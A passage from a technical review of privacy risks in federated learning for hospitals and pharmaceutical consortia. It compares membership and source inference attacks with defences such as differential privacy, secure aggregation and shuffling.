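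AHRQ deals with small groups by banning users from publishing any count between 1 and 10 patients. Federations don't always take such care. Flores et al. and Pati et al. both published the number of cases at each site.

Small hospitals also have the most to gain from joining. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) trained models across 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest with 86 patients. The substantial improvements over local models were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Small patient groups may also become more common. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, points out that doctors increasingly divide common cancers, such as lung cancer, into rarer types with their own treatments.

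### Federations that publish their members

Hospitals' participation is often public. In the EXAM study (Flores et al.), 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The FeTS study (Pati et al.) used scans from 71 sites to develop a model that outlines brain tumours. Both papers list their authors' hospitals. Participation inference would add little to these lists, even though they don't show exactly whose data trained the models. They also include technology companies such as NVIDIA and Intel, and six of the FeTS sites supplied data only for testing.

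Neither list links a patient's record to a hospital, so source inference could still reveal something new. The FeTS paper also withholds the name of a site where some of the tumour outlines drawn by experts were wrong, calling it only "Site 48". Readers can find out which hospitals belonged to the federation, but not which one was Site 48.

Someone who identified Site 48 could embarrass a hospital without learning anything about a patient. The paper prints one of the site's scans, which might help identify the hospital, since other kinds of medical image often carry traces of the hospital that made them. However, the FeTS sites processed their scans in a standard way before training, which may have removed some of those traces.

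### Drug companies that share a model

For drug companies, the most valuable secret can be which company a record belongs to. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) describes MELLODDY, a project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a model to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. The data covered about 20 million compounds, and most of it had no patent protection yet. The companies didn't hide that they were taking part, but none wanted a competitor to learn which compounds it had tested, because that could reveal its business strategy. The project's risk analysis rated this kind of leak at the highest severity.

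The objection that an attacker must already have the record is much weaker for chemical compounds than for patients. A chemist can draw a compound's structure, or take one from their own company's collection, and test whether a competitor has used it.

Such a test would probably succeed on a single company's update. Citing a risk assessment by Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof and colleagues report that membership inference was right more than 90% of the time. The companies therefore used secure aggregation, with an extra mask that hid even the sum of the updates from the server. They rejected differential privacy because it made the model too inaccurate.

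A member could still find out from the shared model that one of the other nine companies had used a compound, but not which company. That company's identity is protected only while the membership stays the same. If a compound's trace appears just after one company joins, the compound probably belongs to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract under which companies may join or leave only in groups.

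An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform's security, and at least three of the companies had to review every later change to the code. Such an audit can show that outsiders can't access the data, but not how much the shared model reveals. The companies accepted the remaining risk for a fairly modest gain, with the shared models typically 4% better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive.

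A newer federation has a similar arrangement. *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, in Science News, reports that five companies joined forces to train OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, while keeping their secrets. *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, from Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform, lists the members as AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda.

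Under Apheris's rules, a company that isn't ready for one training cycle joins the next. If only one company joined late and the others could compare the models from before and after it joined, they might be able to attribute new information to it. The MELLODDY researchers wanted to avoid this situation. Apheris describes its method of combining updates only as "privacy-preserving", so it is hard to judge how serious this risk is.

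The participating companies own the finished model, according to Apheris' *Federated Network* page. They have good reason to be careful about releasing it. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) tested membership inference on the predictions of models trained on molecules and found significant risks in every dataset. Molecules from minority classes, often the most valuable, were particularly vulnerable.

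### What attribution is good for

Hospitals and patients sometimes want to know where data came from. Hatherley and colleagues call the inability to inspect all the data behind a federated model "federation opacity". Suppose a hospital's poor data lead the model to recommend the wrong treatment. If nobody can trace the error to that hospital, it can't be held responsible, and the developers may have to withdraw the model from every hospital and redesign it.

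It is sometimes possible to trace bad data without an attack. In FeTS, the sites reported how well the shared model did on their own test scans, and Site 48's scores were unusually low. The researchers found problems like this only after training, because the bad data had too little effect on the overall score. The method also depends on honest reporting, and a hospital could send false scores to hide its mistakes.

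Attribution might also help patients who withdraw their consent. Hatherley and colleagues imagine James, a man with a history of body dysmorphia, whose hospital uses his data to train a model that rates the attractiveness of people who have had nose surgery. When he objects, the hospital tells him it doesn't need his consent because it hasn't shared his data with anyone. Romandini and colleagues note that EU law gives people a right to have their data erased if they withdraw the consent on which its use was based.

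A hospital should be able to look up whether it trained on James's record, so inference is useful mainly if the hospital kept no log or James doesn't trust the hospital. Even then, inference only locates the data and doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Someone still has to retrain the model without the record or use an unlearning method, which tries to remove the influence of particular data.

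*Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* presents its attack as a way for the server to audit which clients used a person's data. The attack's average accuracy was 88% on the dataset where it worked best, so even there it would misjudge more than one hospital in ten. A positive result alone would not justify accusing a hospital of misusing someone's records.

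Members may also want credit for their contributions, especially if they plan to sell the model. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which is a member's average contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. Suppose a model trained on hospital A's data alone has an AUC of 0.70, one trained on hospital B's alone has 0.64, and one trained on both has 0.76. Starting from an AUC of 0.50 with no data, hospital A adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.12 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.16. Hospital B's is 0.10.

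With ten hospitals, an exact calculation needs a model for each of the 1,023 possible groups. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that most shortcuts require access to each member's data or gradients, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Members could calculate their own scores instead, but the others would then need a way to check those scores.

### Finding who trained on watermarked text

In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) try to attribute data when only sums of the updates are visible. In their scenario, several institutions train a language model together, and some use documents in breach of a licence. The documents' owner has added a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model picks up in training. One kind is a slight preference for words on a secret list, and another is a set of invented facts. The owner can test the finished model for the watermark, but this doesn't show which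 institutions used the documents.

FedAttr tests one client at a time:

1. The server requests several sums of updates from random groups that include the client, and several from random groups that don't. It subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. The other clients' updates cancel out on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of the client's own update.
2. The documents' owner adds this estimate to the shared model and measures how much the watermark score rises. Looking only at the rise matters because the shared model already contains some of the watermark from earlier rounds.
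3. The owner adds up the rises over all T rounds, divides by √T, and flags the client if the result is above a threshold.

The main experiments ran for five rounds with ten clients, three of which used watermarked documents. FedAttr identified all three and flagged no others, while a simple watermark test on each client's actual update wrongly flagged between 57% and 71% of the innocent clients. But each setting had only seven innocent clients and three runs, and 21 correct results out of 21 are compatible with a true rate of false flags of up to about 13%.

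The method did worse when clients had different kinds of data, as hospitals do. At an alpha of 0.1, it identified only 67% of the responsible clients. At an alpha of 0.05, it also wrongly flagged 11% of the clients that were not responsible.

The server receives many sums of clients' updates, and together these can reveal the individual updates exactly. Suppose three hospitals' updates for one parameter are 0.60, 0.50 and 1.40, and the server receives only the pairwise sums 1.10, 2.00 and 1.90. It can calculate the first hospital's update as (1.10 + 2.00 − 1.90)/2, or 0.60. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit only on how much one estimate reveals about one client's update in one round, and they assume that all the clients' data come from the same distribution.

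In FedAttr's main experiments, the server requested 100 sums of client updates per round from ten clients. Ten suitable sums are enough to solve for all ten updates, so a server that kept the sums could almost certainly recover every client's update and use it for source inference. Requesting fewer sums would reveal less but make the test less reliable. With two sums of each kind per client instead of five, FedAttr wrongly flagged 29% of the innocent clients.

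### Who should be allowed to run such a test

FedAttr divides the work so that the server never gets the watermark key and the documents' owner never gets the actual updates. But the owner gets an estimate of every client's update, and could analyze it to answer other questions. A medical publisher that wanted to know which of ten hospitals had copied its textbooks would also receive information about the hospitals' patient records.

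It would be better to send the estimates to an independent auditor whom the hospitals choose in advance. The auditor could report only whether each hospital had used the documents, then delete the estimates. The software that adds up the updates should block any combination of sums from which the server could work out a single update. Given the error rates on uneven data, a hospital should also be able to check its own files before anyone acts on a positive result.

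The server's operator shouldn't be able to start a test alone, because a test that can find misused data can also expose patients and hospitals. MELLODDY's rule that three companies must review each code change shows that even competitors can agree on this kind of check. A patient who wants to know which hospitals used their data could authorise the test and give the auditor the records it needs.

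## What each protection hides

Rules about who may run a membership test work only if the server's operator follows them, but technical protections limit what an operator could learn by ignoring them. Some add noise to what the hospitals send, and others hide which hospital sent it. Noise can protect a patient's record from everyone, including people who only use the finished model. Hiding the sender makes a record harder to trace to a hospital but doesn't change what the finished model reveals.

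### Differential privacy for a record, a patient or a hospital

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can change what an observer sees. De Carvalho Bertoli gives the standard definition. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

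If ε is 1 and the unit is a record, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with the 71-year-old woman's visit in the data as without it. If an attacker initially estimates a 50% chance that the hospitals used her visit, no attack can justify raising that estimate above 73%. An ε of 0.1 lowers this limit to 52%, while an ε of 10 raises it to 99.995%, which guarantees almost no protection.

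Most researchers use a training method called DP-SGD. In each training step, the hospital calculates a separate gradient for each record and clips it, which means shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed maximum. The hospital then combines the gradients and adds random noise. Clipping limits the influence of any one record, and the noise hides the influence that remains. DP-SGD satisfies a slightly looser definition of differential privacy, which adds a small number δ, such as 0.00001, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Differential privacy is called "pure" if δ is zero.

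The unit determines what the noise hides. If the unit is a record, removing a patient's three visits takes three steps, each of which can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. The patient's ε is then up to three times the record's, and the ε of a hospital with n records is up to n times the record's. With an ε of 0.01 per record, an attacker can learn almost nothing about a single visit. But the smallest hospital in the example has 1,000 records, so its ε can be as high as 10, and some results could be about 22,000 times as likely with the hospital's data as without it.

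That is a worst case, and the real change may be much smaller. But record-level privacy gives no useful guarantee about the hospital, and it isn't meant to, because the model should learn a pattern that hundreds of the heart centre's patients share.

A hospital can instead protect all of a patient's records as a single unit. Extra visits to that hospital then don't weaken the guarantee, but each additional hospital still does. If three hospitals each protect the same woman with an ε of 1, her total ε can be as high as 3. The hospitals can't easily correct for this, because they may not know they share a patient.

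Protecting a whole hospital takes much more noise. Suppose the server clips every update to a length of at most 1 and takes a plain average. With ten hospitals, removing one can shift the average by about 0.1, and the noise must hide a shift of that size. With 10,000 phones, removing one shifts the average by about 0.0001, so a thousandth of the noise is enough. This is why Hu and colleagues did not test client-level privacy. They had ten clients, and they point out that it needs a very large number, thousands in one of the studies they cite.

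In that version the server adds the noise, which protects the hospital from outsiders and other members but not from the server. To protect its data from the server too, each hospital would have to add enough noise to its own update to hide everything its patients contributed. The ten hospitals' noise would partly cancel out in the average, but the average would still contain about three times as much noise as when the server adds it.

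### A limit on source inference

The definition of differential privacy also implies a limit on source inference. Hu and colleagues tested the method without deriving this limit. The derivation is short and assumes that the server knows the record z is in the training data, and that each hospital's training messages, taken together, have pure record-level differential privacy with the same ε.

1. Moving z from hospital 3 to hospital 7 changes two datasets, because D₃ loses a record and D₇ gains one.
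2. Each change alters the probability of the messages by a factor of at most e^ε, so the move alters it by at most e^(2ε).
3. Let p be the probability of the messages if z is at hospital 3. For each of the other K − 1 hospitals, the probability is then at least p · e^(−2ε).

If all K hospitals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(z came from hospital 3, given the messages) ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + K − 1)

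The table shows this limit for federations of different sizes.

| ε per record | 2 hospitals | 10 hospitals | 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 45% | 13% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% | 53% |

An attacker could reach these figures only with the most revealing messages possible, so the average success rate would be lower. Still, the limit rises quickly. An ε of 2 is fairly strict for machine learning, but with ten hospitals it would let an attacker be nearly certain about some records.

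The limit depends on three assumptions. The ε must cover every round, but papers sometimes report it for a single round. The guarantee must be pure differential privacy, so the limit doesn't apply exactly to DP-SGD. The hospitals must not send exact record counts, which servers normally use as weights. A server that knew every record except z could find the source by seeing which hospital had one more record than expected. The hospitals could send noisy counts or agree on fixed weights instead.

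The assumption most likely to fail is that the woman's visit is equally likely beforehand to have come from any of the hospitals. If the server knows that the heart centre treats most of the region's elderly heart-failure patients, it might give a 60% chance that her visit came from there before looking for any trace of the visit. With an ε of 0.5, that trace can raise the probability to at most 80%. If the visit left no trace, the probability would stay at 60%. Record-level privacy limits what the server can learn from one record, but it doesn't hide the similarity between a patient and a hospital's other patients.

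### How much accuracy the noise costs

Hu and colleagues trained local models with DP-SGD on data split moderately unevenly (alpha of 1) across ten clients. They tuned the noise to bring source inference accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. The table shows some of the results.

| Data and training method | Attack success without noise | Attack success with noise | Model accuracy without noise | Model accuracy with noise | ε per round |
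|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, FedSGD | 30.9% | 22.5% | 83.9% | 34.7% | 1.8 |
| Purchases, FedAvg | 34.8% | 24.8% | 89.5% | 32.1% | 6.8 |
| Digits, FedAvg | 22.1% | 11.8% | 99.2% | 9.9% | 3.2 |
| Photographs, FedAvg | 55.8% | 19.5% | 70.1% | 9.9% | 2.8 |
| Second handwriting dataset, FedMD | 24.5% | 16.3% | 84.1% | 16.5% | 4.8 |

The noise made the attack less successful on every dataset, but it also ruined the models' accuracy. On a dataset with ten kinds of photograph, the model's accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing, yet the attack still identified the source of 19.5% of the photographs. Perhaps even a very noisy local model tends to predict the classes that are most common at its client.

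Hu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is not a good defence against source inference. Their results support this for very strong noise, but they report only one noise setting for each dataset, so the results don't show whether milder noise would have been a better compromise.

The NIST red-teaming event, in which attackers tried to assign soybean records to four clients, compared two levels of noise. With an ε of 10, de Carvalho Bertoli's attack assigned 25% of the records correctly, about the same as random assignment. But in a separate simulation with the same ε, the model never learned its task. It identified the seed colour only 16% to 47% of the time, depending on the number of local passes, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four colours.

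With an ε of 200, the model was still usable, with an accuracy of 80% to 85% compared with 93% without noise. The formal privacy guarantee is worthless at that level, because it limits the effect of the protected data on the output's probability only to a factor of e^200, a number with 87 digits. The attack's accuracy still fell from 53% to 38%.

Relying on this kind of protection is risky because a different attack may get around it. De Carvalho Bertoli also tested two attacks on one client's model, allowing each to wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members as members. Without noise, a simple attack based on the loss found 12 of the 13 members, and one that combined eight signals found six. With noise at an ε of 200, the simple attack found none and the combined attack found four. A hospital that tested its model with only the simple attack would have thought it was safe.

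*Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* compares record-level and patient-level privacy as defences against its attack, which looks for every client that used a person's data. The average ε was between 15 and 31, so the guarantees were again weak. On computer-generated people, patient-level privacy reduced the attack's accuracy from 89% to 53%, and record-level privacy reduced it from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on their training data but stayed at around 50% on new data.

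On the handwriting data, patient-level privacy reduced the attack's accuracy from 61% to 48%, while record-level privacy barely changed it, from 56% to 58%. The paper concludes that patient-level privacy is the stronger defence. But this difference could be chance, because each figure is an average over only ten people, and on a third dataset the two experiments' results differed by 11 points even without any noise.

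*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* has clearer evidence that the unit of protection matters. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models at each of several strengths of record-level privacy, on electrocardiograms and on mammograms. Stronger privacy lowered the risk from membership inference. But at an ε of 1, the attack's AUC for some patients was higher than the guarantee allows for a single record. The guarantee still holds, because the researchers included or left out all of a patient's records together, and several similar records can reveal more than a single record can. They conclude that protecting every patient requires patient-level privacy.

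Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic than Hu and colleagues about keeping models accurate under differential privacy, and cite recent research in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy very little. The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. In DP-SGD, the noise needed to hide one record reduces accuracy less when the hospital can average over many others. The largest hospital in the example, with 30,000 records, could probably have much stronger privacy than the smallest, with 1,000, for a similar loss of accuracy.

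### Reducing overfitting

Reducing overfitting, which hospitals might try instead of adding noise, did not help against source inference in tests on very uneven data. Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026), in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested three common methods: cropping images at random, switching off random parts of the network during training, and penalising large parameters. The attack found the source of 51.6% of photographs without these measures and between 52.5% and 62.0% with them. For digits, it found the source of 45.0% without them and between 45.2% and 56.1% with them.

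The measures may not really have made the attack more successful. The original attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded on 62.5% of photographs under similar conditions, so results seem to vary considerably between experiments. But if the attack mainly recognises which client has similar records when the data is very uneven, it makes sense that the measures failed to weaken the attack, because reducing overfitting doesn't remove the differences between, for example, a children's hospital's patients and a heart centre's.

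*FinP* instead tries to reduce the differences in clients' exposure to source inference, which is much higher for some clients than for others. This could help a small or unusual hospital, but the risk may still be high even if it is equal for all clients.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update. In the version that Kerkouche and colleagues describe, each hospital adds a secret number, or key, to every parameter, and the keys cancel out in the sum. The arithmetic wraps around to zero at a set number, like a clock. The table shows an example with three hospitals, where the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000.

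| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 60 | 50 | 140 | 250 |
| Key | 712 | 845 | 443 | 0 |
| Value sent | 772 | 895 | 583 | 250 |

Hospital A's 772 reveals nothing about its real value, because every possible value has a key that would turn it into 772. The hospitals can create the keys in pairs, with one hospital adding a random number and the other subtracting the same number.

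Secure aggregation blocks the usual source inference attack. The server needs to compare the ten local models to find the hospital whose model has the lowest loss on the woman's visit, but it now has only their combination. Unlike noise, secure aggregation doesn't make the model less accurate. Hu and colleagues warn that cryptographic methods add a lot of computation and communication, while Kerkouche and colleagues say secure aggregation adds little computation. For a few hospitals with good computers, the overhead is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

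Secure aggregation doesn't change the shared model, so an outsider or the server can test whether the woman's visit was in the training data just as well as before. The server may also still identify the source hospital from marks in a scan, or by knowing which hospital specialises in the patient's disease. With only two hospitals, each can still subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

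### When hospitals miss a round

Secure aggregation becomes weaker if different hospitals take part in different rounds. If hospital 3 contributes to one sum and misses the next, the difference between the two sums contains information about hospital 3. Kerkouche and colleagues use this to find out which clients hold a target record. The attacker needs only the shared model from each round, a list of who took part, and some data similar to the clients'. The method has four steps:

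1. For each round, the attacker simulates updates with and without the target record, and trains a detector that gives each update a score. Updates that include the record tend to score higher.
2. The attacker applies the detector to the sum of the real updates. The score is calculated by multiplying each parameter's change by a fixed number and adding up the results, so the score of the sum is the sum of the clients' scores.
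3. Each round gives one equation, such as "the scores of hospitals 1, 2 and 5 add up to 1.3". The attacker uses all the equations to estimate each client's average score.
4. The attacker then works out which clients most probably have the record, giving more weight to rounds in which the detector works well. These are usually the early rounds, when a single record changes the update more.

An earlier method tried to recover every client's complete update from the sums. Kerkouche and colleagues estimate only a few scores per client, which reduces error and makes their membership inference more accurate. Their attack is passive, so the clients can't detect it.

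If the same ten hospitals take part in every round, the attacker only ever sees the sum of all ten scores and can't separate them. But a power cut or software update can make a hospital miss a round. If each hospital missed one round, and no two missed the same one, the attacker would have ten different sums, enough in principle to solve for all ten scores. In practice the scores change from round to round, so the ten sums would give only rough estimates. A federation can reduce the risk by skipping any round in which a hospital is missing, and by letting hospitals join or leave only in groups, as Oldenhof and colleagues suggest for drug companies.

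### Why shuffling whole updates is not enough

In shuffling, an intermediary called a shuffler collects the hospitals' updates and passes them to the server in random order. The server still receives ten separate models, but without the hospitals' names. It can find the model with the lowest loss on a record, but it can't directly tell which hospital sent that model.

Athanasiou and colleagues show how the server can restore the names. Suppose it has a few records from the heart centre that the centre didn't use for training. The server runs all ten models on these records and assumes the most accurate model belongs to the heart centre. It can then carry out source inference as usual. A drug company might have such records if it knows the heart centre treated some of the company's patients.

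The researchers also tried shuffling each parameter separately, or each layer of the network, so that the first layer of one hospital's model arrives with the second layer of another's. In response, the server can try to reassemble just the last layer, which usually reflects the client's own data most strongly, and use averages for the rest. The table shows how often source inference succeeded on everyday photographs with ten clients and very uneven data. In the last two columns, the size of the server's sample is relative to the target client's training data.

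| Protection | Sample of 0.5% | Sample of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 52% |
| Shuffling whole models | 21% | 45% |
| Shuffling layers | 20% | 42% |
| Shuffling parameters | 16% | 27% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

Shuffling therefore helps most when the server's operator knows little about the hospitals. For hospitals, it may help less than the first column suggests, because the operator can often learn from public sources what kinds of patients each one treats.

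### Shuffling encoded pieces

Athanasiou and colleagues hide the individual models completely by breaking each parameter into pieces that mean nothing on their own. Suppose two hospitals want the server to learn the sum of 0.21 and 0.34.

1. Each hospital multiplies its value by 100, which gives 21 and 34.
2. It divides the result by 3, 5 and 7, and keeps only the remainders. For 21 these are 0, 1 and 0, and for 34 they are 1, 4 and 6.
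3. It writes each remainder as a row of ones and zeros. For the divisor 5, a remainder of 1 becomes 10000 and a remainder of 4 becomes 11110.
4. For each divisor, the shuffler mixes all the hospitals' ones and zeros together.
5. The server counts the ones and gets 1, 5 and 6. The sum must therefore leave remainders of 1, 0 and 6 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The only number below 105 that fits is 55, so the sum is 0.55 and the average 0.275.

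The mixing hides the hospitals' values because a shuffled row of ones and zeros reveals only the number of ones. The remainders keep the messages short. *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning using Unary Encoding* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2024) describes an earlier version without remainders, which wrote out the leading digits of each parameter in ones and zeros and took 1,000 bits per parameter. It sent the other digits in a form that used fewer bits but was less protected. That version reduced the success rate of source inference on handwritten digits from 44.5% to 14.7%.

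The newer method needs about 33 bits per parameter for the same kind of data, compared with 32 for ordinary federated learning. For photographs, it needs 1.81 times as many bits as ordinary training. The hospitals send only the first few digits of each parameter, which lowers the model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. The success rate of source inference fell to the level of guessing in every test, whatever the number of clients. With ten clients and a language model, for example, it fell from 69.8% to 10%.

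This result follows from the design, since the server no longer has separate models to compare, and it doesn't show how well a new kind of attack might do. The server also learns slightly more than the combined model, although the researchers conclude that it learns nothing else. They prove that the shuffled bits reveal no more than the counts of ones, but those counts contain information that the sum doesn't. In the example, the server counts five ones for the divisor 5. If the two values had been 20 and 35, the sum would still have been 55, but the server would have counted no ones. The server can therefore rule out some combinations that the sum alone would allow. The extra information per parameter is small and may be of no use for source inference, but it could add up across the millions of parameters in a large model.

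Otherwise, the method protects the same facts as secure aggregation. The finished model is still vulnerable to membership inference, and Athanasiou and colleagues did not test attacks that compare sums from different rounds.

The hospitals must also trust the shuffler. If it passed on who sent which bits, the server could reconstruct every model. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest a chain of servers, each of which removes one layer of encryption and shuffles the messages again. The order stays secret as long as one server is honest, so if every hospital runs one, each hospital needs to trust only itself. The servers can also prove cryptographically that they haven't altered any messages. Because these proofs take a lot of computation, the researchers suggest requiring them for only some of the parameters, to catch dishonest servers.

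### Hospitals that choose different levels of noise

Shuffling is harder to combine with differential privacy when hospitals choose their own ε. The server gets a better model by giving less weight to noisier updates, but then it has to know how noisy each one is. If only one hospital uses an ε of 8, that number identifies its update even without a name. The server can also use the number to remove some of the noise, which makes it easier to link a hospital's updates from different rounds.

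*IntraShuffler* groups clients with the same or similar ε and shuffles their parameters within each group. The server can still weight the groups correctly, but it no longer receives any client's complete update. In the experiments, the accuracy of an attack that infers what kind of data a client holds fell from 78% to 33%, and attempts to link updates between rounds became almost as inaccurate as random guessing.

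The method works best with large groups, and ten hospitals split among several values of ε would form very small ones. It also requires a shuffler that doesn't cooperate with the server. If the two cooperate, the hospitals have only their own noise to protect them. A small federation would probably do better to agree on one ε and use secure aggregation.

### Checking what the server sends

Secure aggregation and shuffling depend on the server sending out the correct shared model. Kerkouche and colleagues note that a malicious server can alter the model so that the target hospital's update becomes large and the others small. The sum then consists mostly of the target's update. In the source inference attack by Chen and colleagues, the server alters the model so that the model's loss on the target record rises.

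Hospitals can look for this kind of tampering in several ways:

- They can compare a short digital fingerprint of the model that each of them received. Different fingerprints would show that the server had sent them different models.
- They can recalculate the shared model. If the server publishes the masked updates, every hospital can add them up, because the keys cancel out. More elaborate cryptographic checks exist for the same purpose, and Kerkouche and colleagues point out that these add computation without making the model less accurate.
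- Each hospital can test the new model on its own training records. If the loss on the woman's visit jumps from 0.3 to 3.0 while the loss on similar visits hardly changes, the server may have targeted her.

Recalculating the model is the most reliable of the three checks. Comparing fingerprints doesn't help if the server sends the same altered model to everyone. The loss on a single record can change between rounds even if the server has altered nothing, especially when the hospitals' data are uneven. None of these checks can detect a server that follows the procedure and only analyses what it receives.

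### Combining protections

Secure aggregation also reduces the amount of noise each hospital must add for differential privacy. Suppose the finished model needs a certain amount of noise to protect each record. If the server sees every update, each of the ten hospitals must add that full amount, and the sum ends up with about 3.2 times as much as it needs. If the server sees only the sum, each hospital can add about a third as much, and the total is just enough. Some hospitals might tell the server what noise they added, so it is safer for each to add a little more.

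This combination can hide a record in the finished model and make the record hard to attribute to a hospital. It doesn't hide which hospitals took part or what kinds of patients they treat. The table below compares the protections, assuming that ε is small and covers all of training. The participation column shows whether participation is hidden from outsiders, since the server can normally identify its clients.

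| Protection | Record-level membership | Named-client membership | Source | Participation | Patient-level membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level differential privacy | Limits it | Limits it | Limits the record's own trace, but not clues from similar patients | Little or no protection | Weaker for patients with more records |
| Patient-level differential privacy | Limits it | Limits it | Same as record-level | Little or no protection | Limits it, but less for patients of several hospitals |
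| Client-level differential privacy, with each hospital adding noise | Limits it | Limits it | Also limits what updates reveal about similar patients | Limits it | Limits it, but less for patients of several hospitals |
| Less overfitting | Lowers the average risk | Lowers the average risk | No benefit found on very uneven data | Not tested | May leave some patients exposed |
| Secure aggregation | No protection | Hides the hospital's own update if membership is fixed | Blocks the lowest-loss attack if membership is fixed | No protection | No protection |
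| Shuffling whole updates | No protection | Weak if the server knows the hospital's patients | Weak if the server knows the hospital's patients | No protection | No protection |
| Shuffling encoded pieces | No protection | Similar to secure aggregation | Similar to secure aggregation | No protection | No protection |
| Checking the shared model | Prevents only attacks that use tampering | Prevents only attacks that use tampering | Prevents only attacks that use tampering | No protection | Prevents only attacks that use tampering |
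| Restricting access to the finished model | Stops outsiders only | Stops outsiders only | Stops outsiders only | Helps if the member list is secret | Stops outsiders only |
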